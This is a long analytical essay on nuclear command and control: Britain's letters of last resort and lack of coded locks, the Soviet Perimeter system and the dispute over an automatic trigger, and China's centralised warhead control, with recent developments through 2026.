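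Writing the letters is one of the first jobs of every new prime minister. Cabinet Office staff explain the options, and the prime minister then writes to the captain of each submarine by hand. Each letter stays sealed in a safe aboard its submarine. The latest prime minister, Andy Burnham, succeeded Keir Starmer on 20 July 2026. He had four letters to write, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Какие письма пишут британские премьеры при вступлении в должность* (2026), a Russian newspaper article published that day.

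The best-known account of the options comes from an unnamed "veteran nuclear planner" who spoke to the historian Peter Hennessy. The physicist James Acton repeats it in Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007). The letter can tell the captain to:

- put the submarine under American command, if the United States still exists
- sail to Australia
- retaliate
- use his own judgement

These instructions give the captain very different amounts of power. An order to retaliate is a decision the prime minister has already made, much like Eisenhower's instructions. "Use your own judgement" leaves the decision entirely to the captain, which is more than Eisenhower was willing to delegate.

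The government has never confirmed the list. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office admitted holding information about the options but withheld it on grounds of national security (Pashby, 2026, *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM's nuke orders*). The navy burns the old letters when a new prime minister's arrive, and in July the Ministry of Defence said that it held no past versions (Pashby, 2026, *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*).

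Nobody can therefore check, even decades later, whether a prime minister's orders were clear or lawful. The Arms Control Association's *How Will the Labour Party Shape UK Nuclear Weapons Policy?* makes the more modest request that the government explain the legal advice prime ministers receive when they write the letters.

This secrecy is easier to justify than Eisenhower's. Britain has publicly acknowledged since 2008 that the letters exist, and hides only their contents. Gower argues that an enemy has to allow for an order to retaliate, whatever the prime minister wrote. A prime minister who would never kill millions of people in revenge can therefore order restraint in the letter without weakening deterrence, provided its contents stay secret.

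### How a captain would decide that the government is gone

Radio silence alone does not allow a captain to open the prime minister's letter. Under the Polaris-era instructions in the declassified papers, a first envelope was to be opened after either any indication of a nuclear attack on Britain or four hours of silence on all naval broadcasts. That envelope came from the commander of the fleet and set out the conditions for opening a second, which held the prime minister's orders.

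Hennessy says one of the final tests is to listen over several days for *Today*, the morning news programme on BBC Radio 4. The current conditions are secret, but Gower says the process has many stages and takes a considerable time.

A hypothetical example shows why several tests are needed. Suppose that naval broadcasts fall silent for four hours by accident once every ten years, and that an attack destroys the government once every thousand years. Naval silence alone is then a hundred times more likely to result from an accident than from an attack. If Radio 4 is also silent, and the chance of that coinciding with an accidental naval failure is one in 10,000, the odds become a hundred to one that there has been an attack.

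The second result holds only if the two silences have separate causes. A fault in the submarine's receiving equipment could cut off both the navy and the BBC, and then the second test would add very little. The captain could find out by calling home, but the transmission could reveal the submarine's position to an enemy.

Equipment on land can fail as well. *Key UK Nuclear Deterrent Link Destroyed Over Yorkshire* (Campbell, September 2026) reported the "catastrophic mid-air failure" of a relay system for Trident, the missile that British submarines carry. The Ministry of Defence would not say whether the cause was weather or sabotage. One such failure should not cut a submarine off from its orders, because the firing order can travel by several routes. Gower also says that in more than 50 years the system has never failed to deliver a test firing message. That record makes a long silence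 more alarming, since a captain has less reason to blame a routine fault.

### Why Britain has no outside code

Gower traces the absence of PALs directly to the policy of last resort. If a submarine must be able to retaliate after everyone ashore is dead, it has to sail with all the information it needs to launch, so it cannot depend on a code that only a living government could send.

In 1966 Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, recommended PALs to the defence secretary, Denis Healey. The navy's original objection was that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might defy clear orders. The exchange appears in a 2007 BBC investigation, copied in HarpGamer's *British nukes were protected by bike locks*.

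When the BBC published its findings, the Ministry of Defence gave a more practical reason for not using PALs, which it considered "not relevant" to its submarines. It said that launching a Trident missile takes a coordinated effort by key members of a crew of 150, who would have to be satisfied that the prime minister had given the order, according to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007).

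That argument never applied to the Royal Air Force's bombs, which were in service until 1998. One person could arm them with a bicycle-lock key, without a code or a second key. In his post *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod* (2007), the security expert Bruce Schneier accepts that most of the protection was procedural but still finds the arrangement hard to excuse.

The ministry's case is stronger for submarines, because a lone officer cannot launch. But a large crew is much better protection against one disobedient officer than against a shared mistake. If the captain believes that Britain has been destroyed, most of the crew have no independent way to check, because they hear the same silence or hear about it from the same few people. The United States also relied on crew procedure aboard its missile submarines for decades, but eventually decided to add an outside control.

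A crew's discretion can also prevent a launch. Robert Forsyth, a former second-in-command of a Polaris submarine, wrote in a comment on Gower's essay that he and his captain had privately agreed not to fire without clear signs that Britain was under attack. If the BBC was still broadcasting normally, they would have paused even after receiving an order to fire, and might have broken radio silence to contact Britain.

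Gower replied that this was insubordination and had left "a gaping hole in UK and NATO security". Forsyth denied it, saying that the two men had only been working out how to respond if an order did not fit their briefing. The two men's agreement might have stopped a launch ordered in error, but an enemy who learned of it would have had less to fear. Acton had heard from senior naval figures that a captain might use his own judgement even if the letter ordered retaliation.

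Forsyth also argued that international law obliges a captain to judge whether an order is lawful. Gower answered that captains are relieved of responsibility because they do not know which targets the prime minister has chosen. If Gower is right, a captain can veto a launch by refusing to turn the key but cannot weigh what the missiles would hit.

### What happens when contact is lost

A locked weapon fails closed, meaning it stays unusable if nobody sends the code. This protects even against a crew that wrongly believes a war has begun, but it gives an enemy a reason to attack the people who hold the codes. Giving the codes to more people in more places can reduce that danger, but each additional holder weakens the lock.

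The British system fails open, so killing the prime minister and every deputy does not disarm the submarine. After a long enough silence, a captain who has completed the checks can open the letter and, if it permits, fire with the help of the crew. However, the captain both judges that the emergency exists and gains power as a result, so the only remaining protection against a mistake is that others aboard may refuse to help. The letter does not physically restrain anyone, since the captain and crew could still fire the missiles even if it ordered them to sail to Australia.

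American Trident submarines fall somewhere between the two. The launch keys are in a safe, the combination to that safe is in a second safe, and the combination to the second safe has to come by radio. But Schlosser reports that if Washington has been destroyed and no code arrives, the crew can cut the safes open with a blowtorch. The safes therefore only delay a determined crew, though after a false alarm the delay gives a government that is still intact a little longer to contact the submarine.

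## The Soviet Union's collective launch decision and the Perimeter system

Soviet planners chose a different protection against decapitation. A small group of leaders would decide together whether to launch, and in a crisis they could switch on a reserve command post that could order retaliation if the leaders died. Because few documents are public, Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the procedure mainly from interviews, other histories and a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet missile officer.

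### From stored warheads to armed missiles

The Soviet Union controlled its earliest nuclear bombs by having the weapons industry store them as components, which only specialist crews could assemble. In 1958 a new branch of the Defence Ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, took charge of the weapons. Early ballistic missiles stood on duty without warheads, which the directorate's staff would have had to take out of storage, move and attach. A missile unit therefore could not fire without help from a separate organisation, even though the weapons had no coded locks.

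This slowed a proper launch as much as an improper one. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior planner on the Soviet General Staff, said that in the 1960s it took five or six hours to fuel the missiles and attach the warheads. Missiles that took that long to prepare were of little use for retaliation, so the strategy was to strike first, though Danilevich insisted that nobody at the political level ever considered doing it. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records his account as part of a series of interviews with former Soviet officials conducted for the Pentagon.

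Naval crews had more freedom, because they took custody of their nuclear torpedoes when they put to sea. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 tested this arrangement, along with Moscow's control over the short-range nuclear weapons it had sent to Cuba. The Defence Ministry drafted an order allowing General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander on the island, to use those weapons on his own if he lost contact with Moscow. The minister never signed it, and on 27 October Moscow forbade any nuclear use without its approval. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, later said that Khrushchev had already given Pliyev the permission orally. Also on 27 October, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make the submarine B-59 surface. Vadim Orlov, who was aboard, recalled that the captain ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, then calmed down after consulting two other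 officers, one of them Vasily Arkhipov. Popular accounts say that all three had to agree and that Arkhipov vetoed the launch, but Orlov described something closer to persuasion than a vote. Other veterans of the mission doubt that the captain gave the order at all.

In the second half of the 1960s, the Soviet Union began putting missiles in silos and stopped keeping warheads separate from its land-based missiles. The handling units now installed each warhead and passed the armed missile to its crew. By about 1970, Danilevich said, a new missile could be ready to fly in one or two minutes. Moscow could no longer rely on delay to prevent an unauthorized launch, so it needed a better way to control the order to fire.

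### The launch sequence

A government commission recommended that the country plan for a "deep second strike", which meant absorbing an attack and retaliating with whatever survived. The designers of the command system studied, among other things, how many people should take part in the decision. They wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. The procedure that Podvig describes has five steps:

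1. The early-warning system raises an alarm and grades it, for example as "a single target" or "a massive launch".
2. Once the General Staff's command centre has validated the alarm, its duty officer sets up a conference call between the political and military leaders on a secure network called Kavkaz.
3. If the leaders agree, they use portable terminals called Cheget, the "nuclear suitcases", to send a preliminary command. In peacetime the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command makes them able to.
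4. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders decide whether to give the launch order.

Podvig believes the call had to include the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. He acknowledges that there is no reliable information about exactly who was required, but thinks the general secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button* cites an official named Stepankov as saying that at least three people had identical briefcases before the Soviet collapse. It is unclear whether any one of them could veto a launch, since each could have had a briefcase without all of them having to agree.

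False alarms were one reason for involving several people. Danilevich said that firing as soon as sensors detected an attack had seemed problematic because flocks of geese and other things could set off warnings. The General Staff therefore created a procedure "involving several individuals", and the briefcases came later.

The preliminary command let leaders respond to a warning without committing to war. Podvig thinks that for this reason they might have sent it fairly readily, and that even the false alarm of September 1983 could have led to nothing worse than that command. Leaders could also decide against retaliating, for instance if a single missile or explosion looked like an accident. Soviet officials publicly threatened a full response to even one American weapon, but Danilevich said that in reality the leaders "would have gathered together to discuss what to do".

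The need for agreement at the top may not have physically restrained the generals. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) that the Russian and American militaries both held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack. If he was right, the political leader's part in the decision depended on the General Staff's obedience.

### How Perimeter carried the order

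Waiting for explosions gives an attacker time to kill the leaders before they can order a launch. Even if the leaders survive, their order may not get through. A. S. Kalashnikov, who had tested Soviet missiles for decades, estimated that only 2% of the silos that survived an all-out strike would be able to launch, because communications were poor. Research institutes in the missile industry and the armed forces estimated 6% and 10%.

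Perimeter was meant to solve this problem. It used command missiles, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. They would fly over the missile fields and send the launch order to the silos, bypassing every headquarters in between. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the missile force's control systems, told Hines and colleagues that the command missiles' silos could withstand a blast pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre. Ordinary missile silos were built to withstand 100 or somewhat more.

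Blair describes a test on 13 November 1984. The General Staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. The command missile took off and relayed the order to an SS-18, a heavy long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart and seemed unremarkable.

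The United States also had rockets that could broadcast a launch order. Danilevich thought the American system and Perimeter were much the same, but agreed when his interviewer pointed out that somebody had to push a button to launch the American rockets. Perimeter is more controversial because of what would happen on the ground before its rockets launched.

### The people in the reserve post

According to Podvig, the preliminary command also authorized at least one reserve command post to issue a launch order if it confirmed that nuclear explosions had occurred and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

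According to an interview published by Daily Kos (2009), three or four duty officers were stationed in a concrete globe deep underground outside Moscow. They had a checklist with the same conditions, and if all were met they were "empowered to launch the retaliation". Blair also mentions a small team, but says it carried out only "certain mechanical procedures" while machines did everything else. Podvig says nobody outside knows how much freedom the operators had.

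Officers who are empowered to launch can also decide not to. They could wait if the explosions seemed too few or the silence from Moscow had another explanation. A crew trained only to carry out procedures would have to disobey to do the same. There is some evidence that Soviet missile officers did use their judgement. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile-force command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, because the others recognised the order as an error.

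By the count in the first section, Perimeter compares well with Eisenhower's instructions. Suppose three leaders had to agree to the preliminary command and three officers manned the post. An abuser would need all six to go along, knowingly or not, to use the emergency route, so it would be no easier to misuse than the ordinary one. The officers also could not activate their emergency power themselves, as Eisenhower's commanders could after an attack on forces abroad.

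The comparison is less favourable in a real crisis. Once the leaders have sent the preliminary command, their agreement no longer protects against a mistake, which leaves only the sensors and the crew to prevent one. The protection is weaker still in Blair's account, where the General Staff activates the system by sending the radio station part of the unlock codes. He and Podvig may be describing different things, since Podvig is concerned with who had to authorize the step and Blair with who was able to take it. Neither explains how the leaders would switch the post off if the crisis passed.

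### The dispute over an automatic trigger

Blair's article made Perimeter famous as a "doomsday machine". He wrote that electronic devices would detect a break in communications and nearby nuclear explosions, then form and transmit a launch order. The command missiles would launch automatically, followed by the nuclear missiles, without any action by local crews. He based this on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and said that American officials had corroborated key details. The Independent reported the next day that other specialists thought the claim unlikely but "by no means impossible".

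Four former Soviet officials gave the American interviewer, John Hines, conflicting accounts:

| Official and date | Former position | Account of the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, December 1992 | Deputy chief of staff, missile forces | It existed but was switched off, and would be activated only in a crisis |
| Danilevich, December 1992 | Assistant to two chiefs of the General Staff | The idea was "very dangerous" and was never developed in practice |
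| Vitalii Kataev, June 1993 | Adviser in the party's defence department | Leaders could release control to sensors, which would fire the command missiles |
| Viktor Surikov, September 1993 | Deputy director of a missile research institute | His team designed it, but the head of the General Staff rejected it |

Surikov's account casts particular doubt on Korobushin's. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Viktor M. Surikov*, he says that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected the design on Korobushin's own advice. Surikov had little reason to invent the failure of his own project, but Korobushin had a reason to make the automatic system sound ready, since he brought it up while arguing that an American plan to target Soviet leaders would have been futile.

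A 1985 document also supports Surikov. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the party department that supervised the arms industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. He would hardly have written this if such a system had been in service. Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) reproduces the passage and says that the Soviet Union never built the system. In 2025 Podvig still concluded that the idea of fully automated retaliation lacked support among the leaders and that the command system had never operated that way.

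The 1984 test does not contradict him, because it showed only that a command missile could relay an order, not that a machine could decide to send one. Much of the confusion probably comes from the name "Dead Hand", which people have used for both the rockets and the proposed trigger. Danilevich mixed the two in his interview, first describing a missile that would signal "automatic use of the remaining nuclear weapons" after a massive strike, then saying a few minutes later that the automatic idea had been rejected.

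Podvig's view therefore seems better supported than Blair's, although Kataev's testimony is hard to dismiss because he worked close to the decisions and described the sensors in detail. But he was speaking years later and may have recalled an engineer's design as a working system. Surikov confirms that the design existed.

### Whether Perimeter reduced the pressure to fire

Perimeter may have made war less likely by giving leaders an alternative to launching immediately. Without it, leaders who receive a warning must choose between firing at once, perhaps on a faulty sensor reading, and waiting, which could leave them unable to retaliate. With Perimeter, they can send the preliminary command and wait. If no warheads land, the reserve post has no grounds to act.

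Suppose leaders think there is a 10% chance that a warning is real, and that a real attack would have an 80% chance of cutting them off before they could give the order to retaliate. If they fire at once, there is a 90% chance they have started a nuclear war over a false alarm. If they wait, there is an 8% chance they lose the ability to retaliate. A backup that works 90% of the time cuts this to 0.8%, but one that works 20% of the time cuts it only to 6.4%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the benefit of a backup depends on how much the leaders trust it.

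Podvig gives some support to the idea that Soviet leaders could wait before launching. He argues that they were not under pressure to use their missiles before losing them, because they planned to retaliate against a fairly small set of targets. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Danilevich likewise said that a tenth of the original arsenal was thought to be enough. Perimeter, which would get the launch order to the surviving forces, was only part of the reason Soviet leaders could wait.

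Other insiders did not share this confidence. Surikov said that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first, because well-informed leaders did not believe their forces could ride out an attack and respond effectively. Korobushin said his main objective had been a control system that could launch as soon as it detected enemy launches. He said that the order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site from Moscow, and that some missiles were kept ready to fire within 60 seconds. Podvig accepts that the Soviet Union could technically have fired on warning, but thinks its leaders regarded this as too risky.

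As far as is known, none of the false alarms that Podvig reviews led to a preliminary command. This is good evidence of caution but no evidence that Perimeter caused it, because officers had other reasons to doubt the alarms, including the poor record of their equipment.

Perimeter could also have made one kind of accident worse. Suppose leaders had sent the preliminary command during a crisis, and a single American missile, launched by mistake, had then destroyed Moscow. Living leaders might have accepted that it was an accident and held back, but the officers in the reserve post would have seen a nuclear explosion and heard nothing from the capital, which might have met every condition on the checklist. Blair said the system would have launched a massive salvo. He thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis, when leaders would be most likely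 to turn the system on.

### Whether a secret system could deter

Podvig's 2006 article quotes an objection from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a doomsday machine fails because its owners have kept it secret. Eisenhower's secret instructions had the same weakness. To avoid it, Belyakov proposed activating the automatic system in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". North Korea has since gone further by writing an "automatic" nuclear response into a published law.

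The objection that Perimeter was secret does not affect the argument about restraint, since only Soviet leaders had to know about the system to feel able to wait. The objection is much stronger against the claim that Perimeter discouraged an American attack. Blair's account of the 1984 test suggests that American intelligence saw the system working without recognising it.

Soviet leaders could still deter a decapitation strike by other means. An enemy could see their hardened silos, submarines and mobile launchers, some of which might survive to retaliate. Danilevich said Soviet officials repeated the threat of full retaliation at every level to convey that a response was inevitable. But they never tried to explain to the United States the cautious parts of their procedure, such as the wait for explosions. Podvig doubts that the United States would have believed them, since it was sceptical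 of the Soviet promise in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

Blair compared Perimeter with American predelegation, which he described as a doomsday machine with "less technical gadgetry" but more people authorized to launch. The Soviet system withheld the power to launch until leaders judged that a crisis had begun, whereas Eisenhower's commanders had it all the time. The Soviet approach was probably safer in peacetime, but it left the country exposed to a surprise attack that killed the leaders before they could send the preliminary command.

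### Perimeter in Russia today

In 1993 Blair wrote that the system still existed and that Russia was spending lavishly to modernise it. Much less is known about its present condition. The Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* describes a command centre in Russia's newer defence headquarters that manages nuclear weapons according to decisions by the highest political and military leaders. This confirms where an order would normally come from, but not what would happen if the centre were destroyed.

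Podvig wrote in February 2025 that Russia's launch procedure may differ from the Soviet one in some respects but has probably kept the same basic form, because the reasons for it have not changed. He did not assess whether the command missiles are still on duty or who staffs the reserve post. Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear doctrine has allowed for a nuclear response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, before any have landed. Podvig thinks this may be meant partly to keep an attacker uncertain. If Russia came to rely on warning alone, its leaders would need Perimeter less, but they would lose the protection against false alarms that the Soviet Union had from waiting for explosions.

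## China's central control of warheads without advance authority

The Soviet Union built Perimeter so that it could still retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. China was vulnerable to the same kind of attack and had a far smaller arsenal, but as far as outsiders can tell, its leaders have never allowed a commander to use nuclear weapons without a further order. They accept that retaliation might come late or fail altogether, in exchange for a system in which no Chinese officer should be able to start a nuclear war alone.

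### Who can order a launch

In 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test, the Central Military Commission issued regulations that put the country's new missile force under its direct control. The commission is China's top military decision-making body. According to Cunningham, the regulations covered the force's development, deployments, manoeuvres and operations. The other services take their orders through regional commands, but the nuclear missile units have answered directly to the commission ever since. Their service, the Second Artillery, became the Rocket Force in 2016.

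For years the regulations required more than the equipment could do. The Cultural Revolution disrupted work on the command system, and Chinese strategists generally say the force could not launch without help from other units until 1984.

The role of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that leads the Communist Party, is less clear. Cunningham, relying on a Chinese military book from 2015, writes that both the committee and the commission must authorize any alert or use of nuclear weapons. The government mentions only the commission. In April 2026 it told a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that command was "highly centralized" and that forces go on higher alert when the commission orders it (quoted in Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*). The two accounts are compatible, since a government may leave a party body out of a document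 written for foreigners. But the legal framework is secret, so outsiders do not know whether the members vote, how many must agree, or what happens if some of them are dead.

### Where the warheads are and how an order would travel

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China keeps nearly all of its roughly 620 warheads away from its missiles. Many are in a central depot tunnelled into the Qinling mountains in Shaanxi province, and others are at regional storage sites. Each missile base has a unit that looks after its warheads and would help move them to the launch brigades by road or rail. In peacetime, a brigade commander who wanted to fire without permission would usually have only missiles without warheads.

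The early Soviet system was similar, but its warheads belonged to an organisation outside the missile force. China's central depot comes under one of the Rocket Force's own numbered bases. That base has the same rank as a missile base, so a missile base commander probably cannot order it to hand over warheads, but the head of the Rocket Force is above both. Storing warheads separately therefore protects better against a disloyal missile base than against a disloyal Rocket Force headquarters.

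China probably has coded locks as well. In the 1990s its weapons scientists asked the United States for help with them but got none. Cunningham thinks China then developed its own, perhaps with Russian assistance. She argues that the locks made it redundant to store warheads separately, and that China's leaders kept doing so because they cared more about control than about protecting the force from a first strike. She seems right about their priorities, but "redundant" goes too far, because a lock doesn't stop a crew that has the code, as American Minuteman crews once did.

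In 2024 Peter Wood, Alex Stone and Thomas Corbett described China's nuclear command system for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre. Kristensen and colleagues draw on that report and an earlier study for the six stages through which the force would go to war:

1. Units keep up their day-to-day readiness.
2. At "Class 3" alert, missile bases speed up launch preparations and tighten security.
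3. At "Class 2", the bases, their air defences and their ground crews go to maximum readiness.
4. At "Class 1", designated base commanders receive authority to launch once a formal order arrives from the commission.
5. A preparatory order sets the timing. Mobile launchers move to their launch sites and silo crews do their final work.
6. The commission sends the formal order to launch.

In the fourth stage, the base commander still has to wait for the order, so it is not predelegation. The leadership would only have to drop that condition to make it predelegation.

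Cunningham infers that the final order would probably go from the commission's joint operations centre to Rocket Force headquarters, then to a missile base and down to a launch company. An automated network lets headquarters skip levels, so the order could still get through if an attack had destroyed the base in between. Skipping levels helps positive control without giving anyone new authority, but it also removes people who might have noticed something wrong with the order. A 2004 textbook for the missile force provides for officers to deliver orders in person if every link fails, a method that would be of little use to a state that expected to fire within minutes.

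### Why China could afford to wait

China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. If its leaders mean this, they have no reason to let a general use one against an invading army or a hostile fleet, as Eisenhower's instructions allowed, and the system only has to deliver an order to retaliate. The promise may have exceptions, since Chinese officials have said privately that China could respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. But the leadership would make that decision too.

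China's leaders also thought they could absorb a nuclear attack before answering it. Kristensen and colleagues point out that China's mobile launchers can hide in tunnels across vast mountain areas, so even a large nuclear power could not be sure of destroying them all. They also expect any nuclear attack to follow a period of rising tension, leaving time to fit the warheads. From 1974 the army built sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Chinese soil. Satellites that can detect an attack before it lands came decades later.

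This reasoning applies better to the missiles than to the people who command them. Suppose an attack destroys 90 of 100 missiles and half of the remaining ten never receive an order. Five could still reach their targets, which may be enough to deter an enemy. But if the attack also kills everyone authorized to give the order, no missiles will be fired, however many launchers survive in their tunnels. China has reserve command posts but staffs them only when the force is preparing for war. It is not publicly known who could authorize retaliation if the whole commission were dead.

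China may have secretly given someone advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Cunningham found no evidence of predelegation, but Eisenhower's broader instructions stayed secret for about forty years in the United States, a much more open country. The storage of warheads away from the missile brigades is stronger evidence against predelegation, because advance permission would be of little use to a commander who has no warhead. This evidence is weaker for wartime, when the brigades would have the warheads.

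Party control of the army gives China's leaders another reason not to delegate. Cunningham finds that they have long tightly controlled strategic weapons, including non-nuclear ones. A Chinese leader also has to consider whether a general with nuclear authority might become a political rival.

### Moves toward a faster response

Chinese planners have been preparing for more than a decade to respond faster. A 2013 textbook from the army's Academy of Military Science described firing after confirming that enemy nuclear missiles were on their way but before they exploded. Chinese writers call this an early-warning counterstrike, and the Pentagon equates it with launch on warning. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2025) concludes that China is probably adopting it, though it is unclear how much of the force it will cover.

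In 2019 Cunningham thought China was about ten years away from having working warning satellites, but by early 2025 the Pentagon estimated that it probably had five. In 2020 China also began building three fields in its northern deserts, with 320 silos for missiles whose solid fuel lets them launch quickly.

Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, found that China could support a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture because it had sensors, missiles that could fire at short notice, and a command system fast enough to connect them. The army did not yet appear to have adopted that posture. On 27 November, six days after their summary appeared, a Chinese white paper listed early warning and rapid response among the capabilities China was improving. The Arms Control Association notes that the white paper fell short of confirming the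 Pentagon's claim, repeated on 23 December, that China was making progress toward an early-warning counterstrike.

Missiles that have to fire within minutes need their warheads already attached, which would end the separation that has protected China against unauthorized use. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2024 that China had about 24 warheads on missiles. The Pentagon estimated in a December 2025 report that the new silos held more than 100 missiles, but those missiles may not all carry warheads. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no widespread loading of missiles, though they may have missed it. They can match the Pentagon's count of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to the new silos. Some of those warheads may exist but be in storage.

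In a more suggestive exercise in November 2021, officers told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the battalion commander ordered the troops to launch from where they were. It is unclear from the published account whether the unit was nuclear or conventional, or whether it already had permission to fire. If it was a nuclear unit without permission, the army was rehearsing the kind of local initiative that the 1967 regulations were meant to rule out. It could equally have been a conventional unit speeding up a launch that its superiors had already ordered.

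Submarines are harder to control centrally. Some American officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that Chinese submarines carry nuclear warheads on their occasional patrols, but nobody has confirmed it. If they do, those warheads are away from the depots for months at a time. A courier also cannot reach a submerged boat. Cunningham thinks this may lead Chinese leaders to consider predelegation, a possibility she raises for no other part of the force. The leaders could instead rely on a code sent from shore, as the American navy eventually did.

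The Rocket Force also seems to value speed over some kinds of protection. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) reports, citing Logan and Saunders, that the director of an office in the force's equipment research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. The paper does not specify the measures. They could have included a second approval for launch, which would be alarming to lose, or only a slow login procedure. The report therefore does not show that launching a missile now takes fewer people.

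### The safeguards Chinese experts discuss

Chinese experts know that a fast response makes false alarms more dangerous. In 2021 a writer in the army's newspaper used two Cold War false alarms to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if the major powers all raised their readiness. That November, Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed that humans should stay involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

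Most of the specific proposals are technical. A 2021 proposal would have the system compare several radar scans before declaring a target, so that a single odd reading would not set off an alarm. Researchers linked to the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to filter them out. Richter and Tom found few proposals for political rules, such as requiring more people to confirm a warning before anyone acts on it.

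They also doubt that China has a firm rule of "dual phenomenology", which requires two different kinds of sensor to detect an attack independently. The United States uses satellites and radar for this. China has both, but its researchers are more interested in combining data from many sensors into one assessment, sometimes with the help of AI. If a satellite detected what looked like a launch but radar detected nothing, a two-sensor rule would treat the attack as unconfirmed. A fusion program might instead combine the readings into a single 85% probability of attack, and a leader shown only that figure would not know that the sensors disagreed.

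Sensor fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor and keep the system working if one fails. A command centre could also use the fused result as advice while still checking each sensor separately. Richter and Tom accept that they cannot be sure China lacks such a check, and a rule about when to launch nuclear weapons is unlikely to appear in an engineering journal. They have better evidence about what Chinese researchers are trying to improve. They cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which the main worry was missing a real attack.

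These safeguards concern whether a warning is true, and do not guarantee that several leaders will discuss how to respond. Cheng cites an estimate by Kristensen that an early-warning counterstrike would leave only a couple of minutes for deliberation. In that time the commission could hardly meet, let alone consult the Politburo, so the decision would probably fall to whichever leader answered first. An early-warning counterstrike might still weaken the case for predelegation, since the leaders could fire before an attack killed them.

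### Whether control at the top is shared

Central control is different from multi-party authorization. China's system makes it hard for subordinates to fire without the leadership's approval, but it does not stop one leader from making the decision alone.

One man, rather than a committee, appears to have ordered the only known alert of China's nuclear missiles. On 17 October 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union, Marshal Lin Biao put the whole army on alert and dispersed the country's leaders. Lin was Mao's chosen successor and was running military affairs at the time. Cunningham warns that little reliable information exists about the missile force's part in the alert, so others may have approved the order. But the order, which came two years after the regulations, is remembered as Lin's.

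China's constitution also gives the commission's chairman, now Xi, overall responsibility for its work. The other members may advise him, and in practice he may want their agreement, but no public document gives any of them a veto over the use of nuclear weapons.

Since then the commission has lost most of its members. On 28 August 2026 China removed Liu Zhenli and Zhang Youxia, the second-in-command, from the state commission after investigations into suspected violations of discipline and law. Only two of the original seven members remained active, one of them Xi, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). By 23 September the Politburo had expelled both generals from the party and the military, according to The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). The commission still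 had only two filled seats on 4 November, after a round of 33 party expulsions on 29 October, according to Mann's *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026).

How much this matters for nuclear weapons depends on a voting rule that outsiders have never seen. Three simple possibilities show the range. The percentages use the same assumption as the first section, that each official has an even chance of being reachable during an attack:

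| Possible rule | With seven members | With two members |
|---|---|---|
| Four members must agree | Four needed, 50% chance of reaching them | Impossible |
| A majority of sitting members must agree | Four needed, 50% chance | Both needed, 25% chance |
| The chairman decides | One needed, 50% chance | One needed, 50% chance |

Under the first rule, China could not legally retaliate until Xi filled more seats. He probably would not leave his nuclear forces in that condition for months, so the vacancies are some evidence that no such rule exists. The second rule would give the remaining member a formal veto, but that member has good reason not to use it after seeing most of the commission lose their posts. Under the third, the purges did not change who decides, because the decision was never collective.

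If the Politburo Standing Committee must also agree, more people are involved than the empty seats suggest. But Xi leads that body too, so its approval is not fully independent of his. The evidence suggests that in China Xi probably decides, and that many others cannot act without him.

The purges have also made it less likely that anyone else could fire a nuclear weapon. Kristensen and colleagues think that Xi's distrust of his officers makes him unlikely to hand them warheads in normal times. In July 2023 the party replaced the Rocket Force's commander and political commissar with generals from the navy and the air force. But the same distrust could weaken retaliation. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (August 2026) said that acting or unconfirmed officers apparently filled many senior posts. A launch order may have to pass through some of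 these officers.

### Whether a war over Taiwan would lead to predelegation

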